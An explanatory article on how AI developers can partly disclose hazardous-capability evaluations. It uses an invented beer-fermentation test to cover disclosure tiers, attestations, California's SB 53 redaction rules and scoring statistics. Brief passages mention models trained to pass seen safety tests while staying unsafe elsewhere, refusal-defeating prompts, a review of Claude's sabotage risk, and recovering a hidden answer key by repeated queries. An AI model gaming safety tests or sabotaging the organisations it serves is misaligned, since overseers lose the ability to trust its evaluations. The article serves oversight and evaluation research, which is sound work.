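# Partial disclosure techniques for hazardous-capability evaluations

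## What a hazardous-capability evaluation contains and what readers need to check

A hazardous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do or explain things that would help someone cause mass harm, such as making a biological weapon or mounting a large cyberattack. AI developers run these tests on their own models, often before release, and government institutes and independent firms run them too. Developers publish the results in a model report, also known as a system card or model card. Partial disclosure means publishing some of a test and withholding the rest.

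There are good reasons both to disclose details of an evaluation and to withhold them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) argued that evaluation results should keep policymakers informed and influence developers' decisions about training, releasing and securing models. People outside the company need some grounds for believing a result before they can use it this way. But a test of dangerous knowledge contains some of that knowledge, and the details needed to convince a skeptic would often help an attacker too.

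### A test about beer

Real test items can't be published, so the example here is an invented test on a harmless subject. It treats knowledge of fermentation faults, the ways a batch of beer can go wrong, as if it were as dangerous as knowledge of pathogens. A team of evaluators writes 200 four-option multiple-choice questions, 40 on each of five themes: stalled fermentation, off-flavours, infection by wild yeast and bacteria, yeast health, and temperature control. One question is about the most likely cause of a buttery smell in a lager. The team gives all 200 questions to a model, which answers 124 correctly, or 62%. Everything about the test is secret until the team decides to disclose it.

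### The parts of an evaluation

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for what a model report should disclose about a chemical or biological test. They fall into six groups, ranging from the threat that the test addresses to the interpretation of the results. The standard covers only reporting, so a bad test can satisfy it if readers could see from the report that the test is bad. Almost everything on the list interests both sceptics, who suspect that the developer has made its model look safer than it is, and malicious readers, who want the harmful knowledge or a model that has it.

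An evaluation starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and which AI capability would help them. In the brewery test, the threat is an amateur with a home-brewing kit who wants to spoil a commercial brewery's beer and lacks only the know-how. A sceptical reader can use this description to judge whether questions about faults are relevant to that threat. A malicious reader can learn from it which plan experts consider feasible and where beginners get stuck, and can learn more if the description is more precise.

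The next components are the items, which are the questions or tasks, and the answer key, which holds the correct answers or grading criteria. The number and format of the items matter even to readers who never see them. Guessing alone earns about 50 marks on the brewery test, for example, so a score of 124 is less impressive than it first looks. Developers sometimes describe items that they withhold. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exploratory biology test built on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. Readers can learn from this account that the sample is small and that the answers were not public, but not how hard the 21 cases are.

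Readers need to see the questions and answer key to check whether the questions are clear and the answers right, and they have reason to be sceptical. Justen (2025), whom McCaslin and colleagues quote, noted that scores on several public tests had levelled off well below 100%, a sign of errors in the tests. One of these was the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark of proxy questions, which are publishable questions meant to track knowledge too dangerous to test openly. The questions and key are also the part of an evaluation that helps a malicious reader most, because the questions show what experts think is worth knowing and the key supplies checked answers. Shevlane and colleagues point out that other people could also train a model on such a dataset.

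Elicitation means the prompts, tools and extra training that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. Readers can learn almost nothing from a low score without an account of it. Missing tools, rigid marking and needless refusals can all push a score below a model's real ability, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). Safeguards can also make a low score harder to interpret. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator may need to see a model's hidden instructions to tell whether it cannot answer or has been instructed not to. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the possible effect of elicitation with a hypothetical model that averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra supporting software, a larger computing budget and the best of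 five attempts. Details of how evaluators achieved such a gain could help a malicious reader, since the same methods may work on similar models.

Developers also report few details about elicitation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent model reports with the STREAM criteria and lists detailed elicitation conditions and example test material among the weaknesses shared by all of them.

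The grader is the person or program that marks the answers. A few lines of code can grade a four-choice test by comparing letters. Written answers need human experts or another AI model, and a sceptical reader will want to know how often two graders agree. AI graders can also recognise models from their own family and give them higher marks, according to earlier research cited by McCaslin and colleagues. A marking scheme for written answers lists what a good answer must contain, so it is nearly as useful to a malicious reader as the answer key.

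Scores need an estimate of how much they could vary by chance. If the 200 brewery questions are independent, the standard error of the 62% score is the square root of 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200, or about 3.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 69%.

To interpret a score, readers also need a human baseline, meaning the score of people of stated expertise on the same test. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, reports that an early variant of OpenAI's model scored about 61% on a set of virology questions, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. Without the baseline, 61% could look mediocre. SecureBio also states that it ran the questions at least ten times and left out those the model refused. The figure therefore measures how often the model is right when it answers, and a customer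 facing the full safeguards may get fewer correct answers. A malicious reader would learn little about virology from these details, but would learn which model to try.

The last part is the interpretation, where evaluators say what the score implies about danger. McCaslin and colleagues want them to state, preferably before running the test, which scores would be strong evidence that a capability is present or absent. In their worked example, any score below 60%, which is what a novice gets, is strong evidence against expert-level ability. By that threshold, the model in the brewery test needed 120 correct answers and got 124, but luck could easily account for a dozen. A sceptic would want to know whether the evaluators chose 60% before or after they saw the score. The interpretation contains less hazardous detail than the other parts, though anyone looking for a dangerous model could learn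 from it that one has crossed a danger threshold.

### Four levels of checking

Checkability is how far an outsider can test a published result. It has four levels, which call for different material:

- Recomputing the arithmetic: the outsider has the counts behind the headline figure and confirms that they produce it. 124 out of 200 is 62%, and the five theme totals add up to 124. This catches slips. It does not catch a made-up 124.
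- Judging validity: the outsider knows enough about the test to decide whether it measures what its makers say it measures.
- Rerunning the test: the same 200 questions go to the same model under the same conditions, and someone other than the original team sees what comes out.
- Rebuilding it independently: the outsider writes 200 new questions from the published description, recruits other brewers for the baseline, and finds out whether the conclusion survives.

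Validity is the hardest of these to assess. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) contains a scoring rubric for it that was written for a different kind of AI study but is usable here. A sound evaluation defines its target precisely, separates it from neighbouring abilities, and addresses rival explanations such as memorisation. A model might get the butter question right because its training data included the textbook name for that fault, yet be no help to someone working with a real fermentation tank. Readers cannot rule this out from the total score, even if it was calculated correctly.

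*AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) describes the Association for Computing Machinery's distinction between reproducible and replicable results. A result is reproducible if a different team gets it with the same set-up, and replicable if a different team gets it with a different set-up. Rerunning an evaluation matches the first and rebuilding it matches the second. Rerunning a secret test requires the actual items, or the cooperation of whoever holds them, whereas rebuilding it requires only a good description.

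The levels have no fixed order, and an evaluation can meet one without meeting another. *More Context, Same Budget* (2026), a paper about how AI systems retrieve stored information, is unusually frank about which levels it meets. An independent verifier recomputed its results from a sealed package of files. But outsiders cannot rerun the work from its source documents, which are not public, and the published description omits details they would need to reproduce the method in full. In a hosted test, the holder runs or scores the test for outsiders without showing them the items. Outsiders can therefore get a rerun, but they may have little basis for judging whether the questions are good.

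Secrecy explains only some of what readers cannot check today. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results on 635 AI benchmarks of all kinds. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores diverged beyond a 5% threshold in about half the cases. Developers could close a good part of this gap at almost no risk, because settings such as the limit on answer length are not sensitive information about weapons.

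Reruns can give different results even when an evaluation is fully public. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes an attempt to rerun three models on fourteen public benchmarks. On one benchmark, the rerun followed the official recipe but used different questions because the data rows were in a different order. A small mismatch between a developer's score and an outsider's is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty.

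When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues accept an attestation instead. In an attestation, an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, states that it has seen the withheld details and reports what it found. The public can't check those details and has to trust the independent party's account.

### How information gets out

Leakage is hazardous information that a disclosure gives away, directly or by inference. The vocabulary for it comes largely from philosophy. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He classified these hazards by the form the information takes. They include data hazards, which are specifics such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and idea hazards, which are general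 ideas that a capable person could work out alone.

The most obvious way for an evaluation to leak hazardous information is to publish it directly, in a test item, an answer, or a transcript of the model explaining something it should not. Shevlane and colleagues add two more sources of leakage, elicitation techniques (especially those that took expertise or long experimentation to find) and any model that researchers have deliberately trained to be dangerous.

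Naming a dangerous topic can help an adversary even if no details are disclosed. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, because drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk of harm even when the idea is already public. Most ways to do harm work poorly, so an adversary has to search for the effective ones. Defenders who publish a careful list of their worst worries do much of that search for him. In the brewery test, the five theme names would be enough to give an adversary a starting point, and the theme scores would also show where the model helps most. Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because people infer that whatever someone is hiding must be valuable.

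A result alone can have the same effect. Shevlane and colleagues cite the saying that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible, and they urge caution about publishing results that demonstrate a new offensive technology. This concern applies more strongly to a surprising success than to a failure or a modest gain.

Outsiders can also infer answers from repeated queries. Suppose the brewery team publishes its questions, keeps the key private, and offers a service that returns the total mark for any answer sheet. Someone could submit a sheet, change one answer, and submit it again. If the total rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. If it stays the same, both are wrong, and one more try decides between the remaining two options. This takes at most two extra submissions per question, so 401 submissions are enough to recover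 the key to all 200 questions.

The remaining way an evaluation can help a malicious reader is by showing which model is strongest at what. SecureBio's public dashboard of benchmark results gives policymakers a record of progress, but it could also help a malicious reader choose a model. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sorts the contents of evaluations into public, restricted and private tiers. It advises against singling out models that combine hazardous knowledge with weak safeguards, except for models already on public release, on the grounds that naming those lets outside security experts help. The exception seems partly right, since anyone can test a released model, but a ranking still saves them the work of testing.

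Shevlane and colleagues describe two more risks of reporting that don't involve weapons knowledge. Rivals who see one another's results before release may rush out their own models and neglect safety, so they suggest that developers could tell each other only when a model has passed some high threshold, and share the details at launch. Developers may also train a model to pass a test they have seen, so that it looks safe on the test but may be unsafe elsewhere. Contamination is a separate reason for secrecy. It occurs when test items end up in training data by accident and the model scores well from memory, and it can affect tests of harmless capabilities as much as hazardous ones.

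## Sorting an evaluation's contents into public, restricted and private

A developer can show different parts of an evaluation to different people. The Frontier Model Forum based its three reporting tiers for AI-biology evaluations on this principle, after discussions with experts, and describes the tiers as preliminary. By default, information should be shared with a wider audience only when there is high confidence that doing so will cause no harm.

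### What goes in each tier

The public tier holds 11 of the 18 entries on the Forum's list, including the research question, the general scientific field, the broad method, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. Developers who use a public benchmark should publish its methods and results in full. For a private test, they should publish the overall accuracy, any human baseline and one example question, after removing hazardous details such as the name of a virus.

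The restricted tier is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other AI developers. Their members can see the full threat model, the detailed methods and interpretation of the results, and some information about elicitation. But the Forum would mostly withhold the threat models for the very worst scenarios, even from them.

The private tier contains specific exploitable flaws in a model, the data used to train a model for the test, and private question sets. Only those who need this information to make a decision should get it, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency.

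The brewery test could be sorted like this:

| Tier | Parts of the brewery test | What its readers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The aim, the format, the model's name, the score of 124 out of 200, the novice baseline of 60%, one redacted question, the limitations | The arithmetic, and roughly whether the format suits the aim |
| Restricted | The full account of how an amateur would spoil a brewery's beer, the five theme scores, how the team wrote the questions, the prompts and tools it gave the model | Whether the test fits the threat, and whether a new test built the same way gives the same answer |
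| Private | The 200 questions and the key, any prompt that reliably defeats the model's refusals, any brewing data used for extra training | The quality of each question, and the score itself through a rerun |

The theme names are a borderline case. The Forum allows a public report to mention a sub-field, but evaluators may withhold it if the results make it sensitive. The brewery theme names alone would give an adversary a starting point, so the cautious choice is to restrict them too.

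The security of a restricted tier depends on the people with access to it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes protections that other industries already use, including logs of who opened which file, accounts that expire automatically and supervised reading rooms. With these, an outside brewer could read the 200 questions without taking a copy home. The brewer would still remember some of the questions, and according to the paper, evaluators who work for several AI companies may accidentally carry know-how from one company to another.

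### When the result decides the tier

Eight of the 18 entries are marked with an asterisk because their tier may depend on the result. Four of these are normally public: the models tested, the example tasks, the method of analysis and the main findings. But if a test uncovers a flaw that attackers could exploit, for example, the Forum wants the findings kept from the public until the developer has fixed the flaw. Information can also move to a less restricted tier. A specific flaw is private, but the fact that some model has one can be shared with trusted networks if the report names neither the model nor the method.

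Some experts go further and argue that developers should disclose more of every part of an evaluation when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability (an "inability claim"). The Frontier Model Forum reports two reasons: details of the test are less likely to help anyone cause harm if the model really lacks the capability, and outsiders need those details to review a claim on which a safety argument rests. But once a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer might publish little more than an overall risk level.

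The need for outside review is a strong reason to publish an evaluation's details, because a false claim of inability could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. For example, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that this is likely, judging by the public evidence. But it estimates that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources on one automated task, so the model's score there may understate its ability. This estimate was possible because Anthropic had published the model's limits of two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The review also objects that, as far as Anthropic had disclosed, no third party had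 assessed the non-public evidence.

The argument from harmlessness is weaker. The brewery answer key would help a saboteur even if the model had scored zero, because the key is correct whatever the model knows. The argument also assumes that the model really is incapable. If the team elicited its capabilities badly, they would be publishing details about a model that is more dangerous than they think. A claim of inability is therefore a reason to be more open about elicitation, grading and the model's wrong answers, but it gives little reason to publish the questions and the key.

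Disclosing less after a bad result also lets readers infer that the result was probably bad. Suppose that one brewing model in five crosses the danger threshold, and that developers withhold the theme scores for nine in ten of the models that cross it and, for unrelated reasons, one in ten of the others. Out of 100 models, 20 would cross the threshold, and 18 of those would have missing scores. Another 8 would have missing scores among the 80 that do not cross. A reader who sees that a model's scores are missing can therefore put the chance that it crossed the threshold at 18 in 26, or 69%.

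Readers' ability to infer a result from a gap in a table matters less if the developer announces the overall result anyway. Changes in safeguards can also reveal that result. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it turned on stronger protections known as AI Safety Level 3 and explained that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons.

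A specific omission does more damage than a general one because it shows an adversary where to look, as when the brewery team publishes four theme scores but leaves out the one for infection. The team could prevent this by deciding before the test which figures it will publish and keeping to that list whatever the results. But the list would have to be safe to publish even with the worst possible result, so the public would see less after a reassuring one, when the case for openness is strongest. A reasonable compromise is to fix the public part in advance and give outside reviewers more material when the developer claims that the model lacks the capability.

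Result-dependent rules also need a clear result, which evaluations often fail to provide. The brewery model passed its 60% threshold by a margin that chance could explain, so chance could also determine how much the public saw. The same model can also fall on both sides of such a rule. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help with *known* chemical and biological weapons, while claiming that it falls short on novel ones. Under a result-dependent rule, an evaluation that bears on both questions would have to be both secret and open.

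### Elicitation methods and expiry dates

The experts behind the tiers disagreed about whether developers should publish their elicitation methods. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many favored publication, partly so that other researchers could reproduce the results. Others worried that it would draw attention to dangerous capabilities and help people misuse the models. Elicitation went into the restricted tier because there was too little agreement to make it public.

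The Forum suggests that developers could still publish the hours they spent and general principles, such as whether the model had tools. The brewery team might report that it spent 60 hours on prompts and gave the model a search engine. Readers would learn how much effort the team had made, but not whether the prompts were any good.

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, generally favours publication. It asks for a detailed account of elicitation and exempts only what is sensitive, such as methods that would help attackers undermine a model's safeguards. This seems the better rule. A new way to defeat refusals should be withheld, but a token limit or a standard search tool is no secret, and hiding it mostly protects the developer from criticism.

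The Forum says that developers may share a specific vulnerability more widely once they have patched it, or after a preset time, for example 12 months. A deadline gives the developer a reason to fix the flaw and gives the public an eventual record of it. But the flaw may still be open when the time runs out, particularly in a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, since the developer can't recall the copies. Developers also release new models quickly. Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and released the system card for Opus 4.8 in May, so a disclosure after 12 months could easily concern a model that most customers have stopped using.

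The Forum applies this provision to vulnerabilities in models. Extending it to test questions would be a mistake, because a patch can stop a model from explaining how to infect a fermentation tank, but the method in the correct answer will work just as well next year.

### Leaving details out with an attestation

The tiers determine who may see a detail, but they don't give everyone else a way to know that it exists and supports the conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues address this with attestations. Under STREAM, a model report loses no marks for omitting sensitive information if it meets two conditions. The report must state explicitly that the developer shared that specific information with an independent party, and that party must provide a relevant attestation. Each criterion is worth up to one point, so a developer can in principle get the full point for a detail that the public never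 sees.

"Sensitive" here covers risks to national security, proprietary methods and anything else that would be inappropriate to publish. STREAM marks the places where such problems are likely, but developers may use attestations elsewhere too, so the rule is only as demanding as the attestation. For the brewery test, an independent brewer could write "we received the 200 questions", which is relevant to the omitted information but doesn't help a reader judge the test. A much more useful statement would be "we read all 200 questions, agreed with the key on 191 and think that 30 are too easy".

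An attester also needs enough access and time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that outside evaluators often get limited information that they can't verify and have days rather than weeks to work. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only query the model and get minimal information about it. At the highest, they can examine its internal workings and get comprehensive information. Readers could weigh an attestation more easily if it named the attester's level of access.

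A good example of the practice comes from outside weapons testing. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, the unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organisations that use it. The public version had five redactions. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers assessed them on four points:

- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much
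- whether its stated reasons were right
- whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether the hidden text mattered to any of the reviewers' disagreements with the report

Anthropic labelled four redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and that Anthropic should also have cited operational security for the public safety redaction. It concluded that publishing the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little harm. The redacted text did not influence METR's conclusions much.

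This is far more informative than a note that someone has seen the file. However, the reviewers acknowledge that Anthropic also told them things in private correspondence, and that they did not assess whether each of those belonged in the report. Outside review can also change the public text. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of another Anthropic report's section on automated research, and said it expected the public version to change along the lines of the updated review.

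### California's rule on redactions

STREAM is voluntary, but California has made a weaker version of the same idea compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first law on frontier AI safety in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

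*California SB 53* (2025), whose full text is in AGORA, lets a developer redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must then describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

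If the law applied to the brewery test, the team normally could not black out text without explaining why. It would have to write something like "we removed a description of one contamination method, because it could help someone spoil beer". The team could say less if that explanation revealed too much.

Some redactions that predate the law would fit it poorly. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) opens by listing what the company removed: proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that were still changing. The first two correspond to grounds for redaction in the law, but being preliminary is not in itself a ground.

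The redaction rule does not require anyone outside the company to see the missing text. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to give the state's Attorney General access to the unredacted safety protocol, according to LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, but Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A dishonest description of a redaction might break that rule, and investigators should have an original to compare it with because of the five-year requirement.

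The larger weakness is that the law asks for summaries of assessments, and the duty to describe and justify redactions apparently doesn't cover what a summary leaves out. A developer could write "the model scored 62% on a private test" and omit the questions, the theme scores and the elicitation without having to explain the omissions.

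## Publishing scores without the questions

The simplest form of partial disclosure is to publish a test's scores and keep its questions secret. An attacker learns little from this. How much a sceptic learns depends on which numbers come with the score, since "the model scored 62%" is almost impossible to check on its own. The brewery team could publish all of the following without revealing anything about brewing:

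| Figure | Brewery test | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 200, with four options each | Check that the percentage is possible, and allow for guessing |
| Number of runs | One | Judge how much the score would vary on a repeat |
| Average score | 62% (124 right) | Compare it with other models and with people |
| Standard error | 3.4 points | See how far luck could have moved the score |
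| Refusals | None | Recompute the score with and without them |
| Human baseline | 60%, from novices | Judge whether 62% is high |
| Threshold, fixed before the test | 60% | Rule out a threshold chosen to suit the result |

STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, covers most of these. It asks developers to report the number of runs, the uncertainty, and a representative statistic such as the average or the maximum.

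### Checking that a score is possible

When every answer is either right or wrong, only certain percentages are possible. A single run of the 200-question brewery test can score 62.0% (124 right answers) or 62.5% (125), but nothing in between. If the team reported 62.3% for a single run, a reader would know that something was wrong, because that score would require 124.6 right answers. An average of 62.3% over ten runs is possible, since it requires 1,246 right answers out of 2,000.

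This check, called GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), comes from psychology. *The GRIM Test* describes a trial on 260 recent articles from leading journals. Only 71 were suitable for the check, and 36 of those appeared to contain at least one impossible average. Typing errors and unreported exclusions can also produce impossible averages, so finding one does not prove fraud.

GRIM works well only on small tests. A single run of 200 questions can produce only 201 of the 1,001 one-decimal percentages from 0 to 100, so the check would catch about four in five scores that someone made up at random. With 1,000 answers or more, every one-decimal percentage is possible and the check catches nothing. Five runs of the brewery test reach that limit. The team could restore the check by publishing a second decimal place or, better, the number of right answers.

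The check also fails when graders give partial credit. With half marks, the steps between possible averages are half as large, and if an answer can earn any fraction of a mark, almost any average is possible. A reader has to know the marking scheme before calling a score impossible.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of Beam, an open-weight model, including a biology test called World-Class Biology. The test has 96 written-answer questions, which a jury of AI models marked right or wrong. The company ran it three times, for a total of 288 answers, and reported a score of 37.9%. No whole number of right answers gives that score, since 109 make 37.847%, which rounds to 37.8%, and 110 make 38.2%. The cause is probably a harmless rounding error, in which someone rounded 37.847 to 37.85 and then to 37.9. The report also puts the leading model, which scored 47.9%,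 10.1 points ahead of Beam, which fits a Beam score of 37.8% better than 37.9%. A reader who has never seen the questions can therefore be fairly sure that Beam got 109 answers right.

### How far luck could move the score

The standard error comes from the variance of a single mark. If the model has a 62% chance of getting a question right, the variance of its mark is 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.2356. Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

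SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is 3.4 points for 200 questions, as quoted earlier, and 7.7 points for one theme of 40 questions. A theme score of around 62% therefore has a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 77%.

These figures treat the 200 questions as a random sample from a much larger pool that the team could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts from the same assumption and separates two kinds of luck. One is which questions ended up in the test. The other is how the model happened to answer them, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If evaluators ask each question K times, the variance of the average score is

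Var(score) = (V_items + V_runs / K) / n

V_items measures how much the model's long-run success rate varies between questions, and V_runs measures how much its mark on the same question varies between runs. Extra runs shrink only V_runs / K.

Suppose the brewery model always gets 100 of the questions right, always gets 52 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 48. Its average is 62%, V_items is 0.1756 and V_runs is 0.06. The standard error is 3.4 points with one run and 3.0 with ten, and more runs would barely lower it further. To learn more about the model's knowledge of brewing, the team would have to write more questions.

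Miller warns against the common mistake of treating ten runs of 200 questions as 2,000 separate questions. This mistake would give the brewery team a standard error of 1.1 points, about a third of the correct figure. Readers can catch it without seeing the questions, because a score of 62% with a standard error of 1.1 points implies about 2,000 independent answers, and the team has only 200 questions.

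Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, is also an unreliable way to make a score more precise. At zero, the model should give the same answer every time, so the score looks perfectly repeatable. But a question it used to get right 60% of the time may become one it always gets right, and one it used to get right 40% of the time may become one it always gets wrong. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance between questions and leaves the score no more precise than a single ordinary run.

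Anyone rerunning a test needs to know the two kinds of luck separately. If an outsider puts the same 200 questions to the same model, the choice of questions can't cause a difference in the score. In the brewery example, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of only about 2.4 points, so a second score of 54% would suggest that the model or the set-up had changed. A reader who knew only the overall standard error of 3.4 points would expect differences about twice as large and might attribute the drop to chance.

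Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers an open-weight coding model, gives intervals that combine the uncertainty from the choice of questions with the variation between runs. Its evaluators used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. They drew questions at random, allowing repeats, then drew from each question's runs in the same way and averaged the results. They did this 1,000 times and used the spread of the averages as the interval. On a 100-question test about human pathogens, run seven times, the model scored 31.2% with a margin of 7.8 points. A reader can't tell how much of that margin comes from the choice of questions, and so can't tell how close a rerun should come to the published score.

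Meta acknowledges this limitation, and could fix it by publishing two numbers instead of one. The method also counts some of the random variation between runs twice, because each question's average already contains it. The effect is small, and with the brewery figures and ten runs it would raise the standard error from 3.01 points to 3.06.

### Questions that come in groups

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. If the brewery test instead had four questions on each of 50 spoiled batches, a model that misunderstood one batch might get all four of its questions wrong. In the extreme case, where the four answers are always all right or all wrong, the test is only as precise as one with 50 independent questions, and the standard error doubles to 6.9 points.

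The usual correction is a clustered standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the marks on two different questions from the same group, s̄ is the average mark, and the sum covers every such pair, counted in both orders. The extra term is positive when the model tends to get related questions right or wrong together. Miller found that this correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

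Readers therefore need the number of groups as well as the number of questions. World-Class Biology's 96 questions belong to 46 scenarios, and Reflection reports both figures. Even without correcting for the grouping, the standard error for one run would be about 5 points. Beam's eighth place among 13 models means little given an error that large, because the model just above it got one more answer right out of 288 and the two just below each got one fewer.

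### Comparing two models

Much of the safety case for an open-weight model rests on comparisons. Meta and Reflection both argue that their models add little to the risk from models that anyone can already download. What matters for this argument is the uncertainty of the difference between two scores, which depends on how similarly the models behave:

SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

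Here, r is the correlation between the two models' per-question marks. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so r is usually positive, and a paired comparison, which accounts for r, is more precise than comparing two separate scores.

On a 200-question molecular biology test, Meta's model scored 32.7% (±5.8 points) and Qwen3-Coder, an existing open model, scored 38.5% (±6.8 points). If the two models' scores on individual questions were uncorrelated, the 5.8-point difference would have a margin of error of 8.9 points and could easily be due to chance. If the correlation were 0.6, the margin would be 5.7 points and the difference would just pass the usual test of significance. The correlations in Miller's invented examples range from 0.37 to 0.64, so the difference here may or may not be significant. Publishing the correlation would let readers determine which, without revealing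 anything about biology.

Small tests can also miss real differences. For an example with 198 questions, almost the size of the brewery test, Miller calculates that if each model is run once, their true scores must differ by 13.2 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten runs each, the required difference falls to 7.5 points. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 970 questions, even with no variation between runs. Finding "no significant difference" between a new model and an old one on 200 questions is therefore weak evidence that the new one is no more dangerous.

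### What the percentage is a percentage of

A developer can change a score considerably by changing which responses count. The most common choice is whether to count refusals. Suppose a more cautious model takes the brewery test, gets 110 questions right and 60 wrong, and refuses the other 30. It scores 55% on all the questions, which is below the 60% threshold, but 64.7% on those it answered, which is above it.

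Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things. The 55% reflects what an ordinary user would get from the model. The 64.7% estimates the model's score if someone got past its refusals, assuming it would do as well on the refused questions as on the rest. That assumption is doubtful, because models probably refuse the most sensitive questions most often, and those may be harder or easier than average. A reader who has all three counts doesn't have to rely on it. The model would score 55% if it got every refused question wrong and 70% if it got every one right, so its score without refusals should lie between the two.

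Excluding refused questions raises Beam's score on World-Class Biology from 37.9% to 39.8% and its rank from eighth to sixth. Reflection publishes both scores and warns that the higher one may be based on different questions for different models. It did not classify refusals on its other three biology knowledge tests, where a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Meta does better by giving refusal rates for four models on 13 tests. Most are zero and the highest is 3.75%, so readers can see that refusals hardly affected the scores.

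How failed attempts are counted can also change the denominator. Beam made 30 attempts at a DNA-design task from ABC-Bench, a set of biology tests for AI agents, and has a published success rate of 82.1%. That rate is 23 out of 28, because Reflection left out two attempts that ran out of time after repeated faulty commands. No whole number of successes out of 30 gives 82.1%, since 24 make 80.0% and 25 make 83.3%. Reflection discloses the omission, but a model that runs out of time has arguably failed, and counting those attempts as failures would give 76.7%.

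Some scores cover only part of a test. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions, of which 172 need images. Beam scored 52% on the other 107, and Reflection cautions that this score does not indicate Beam's performance on the full test. Meta used the 101 text-only questions from an earlier release. The expert baseline was 21.1% on the 107 questions and 22% on the 101. Two scores under the same test name can come from different questions, so a reader needs to know the test's release date and the subset's size before comparing them.

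Repeated attempts raise a similar problem. If the brewery team gave credit for any question the model got right at least once in ten runs, the score would rise from 62% to about 74%, because the model would get credit for nearly all of the 48 even-chance questions. Meta scores its hacking challenges this way, on the grounds that real attackers can try more than once. This makes sense for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attempt worked, but less sense for a quiz, since a saboteur with several conflicting answers about yeast may not know which one is right.

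### Baselines and thresholds

Human baselines are also uncertain, though developers often leave out the error bars. Meta prints its expert scores with a margin of "±0.0", which implies that the experts' average is known exactly. Suppose the brewery team's 60% baseline came from ten novices whose scores had a standard deviation of 10 points. The baseline would then have a standard error of 3.2 points. The model's 2-point lead over the novices would have a standard error of 4.7 points, so the team could not tell whether the model outperformed the average novice.

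Human participants may also take a different test from the model. In the molecular biology test that Reflection used, Beam answered all 200 questions, while the experts answered only those that matched their expertise. This probably favoured the experts, which makes Beam's score of 48.5% against their 33% more impressive. In their checklist, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to describe such differences, along with who the participants were and how the evaluators recruited them.

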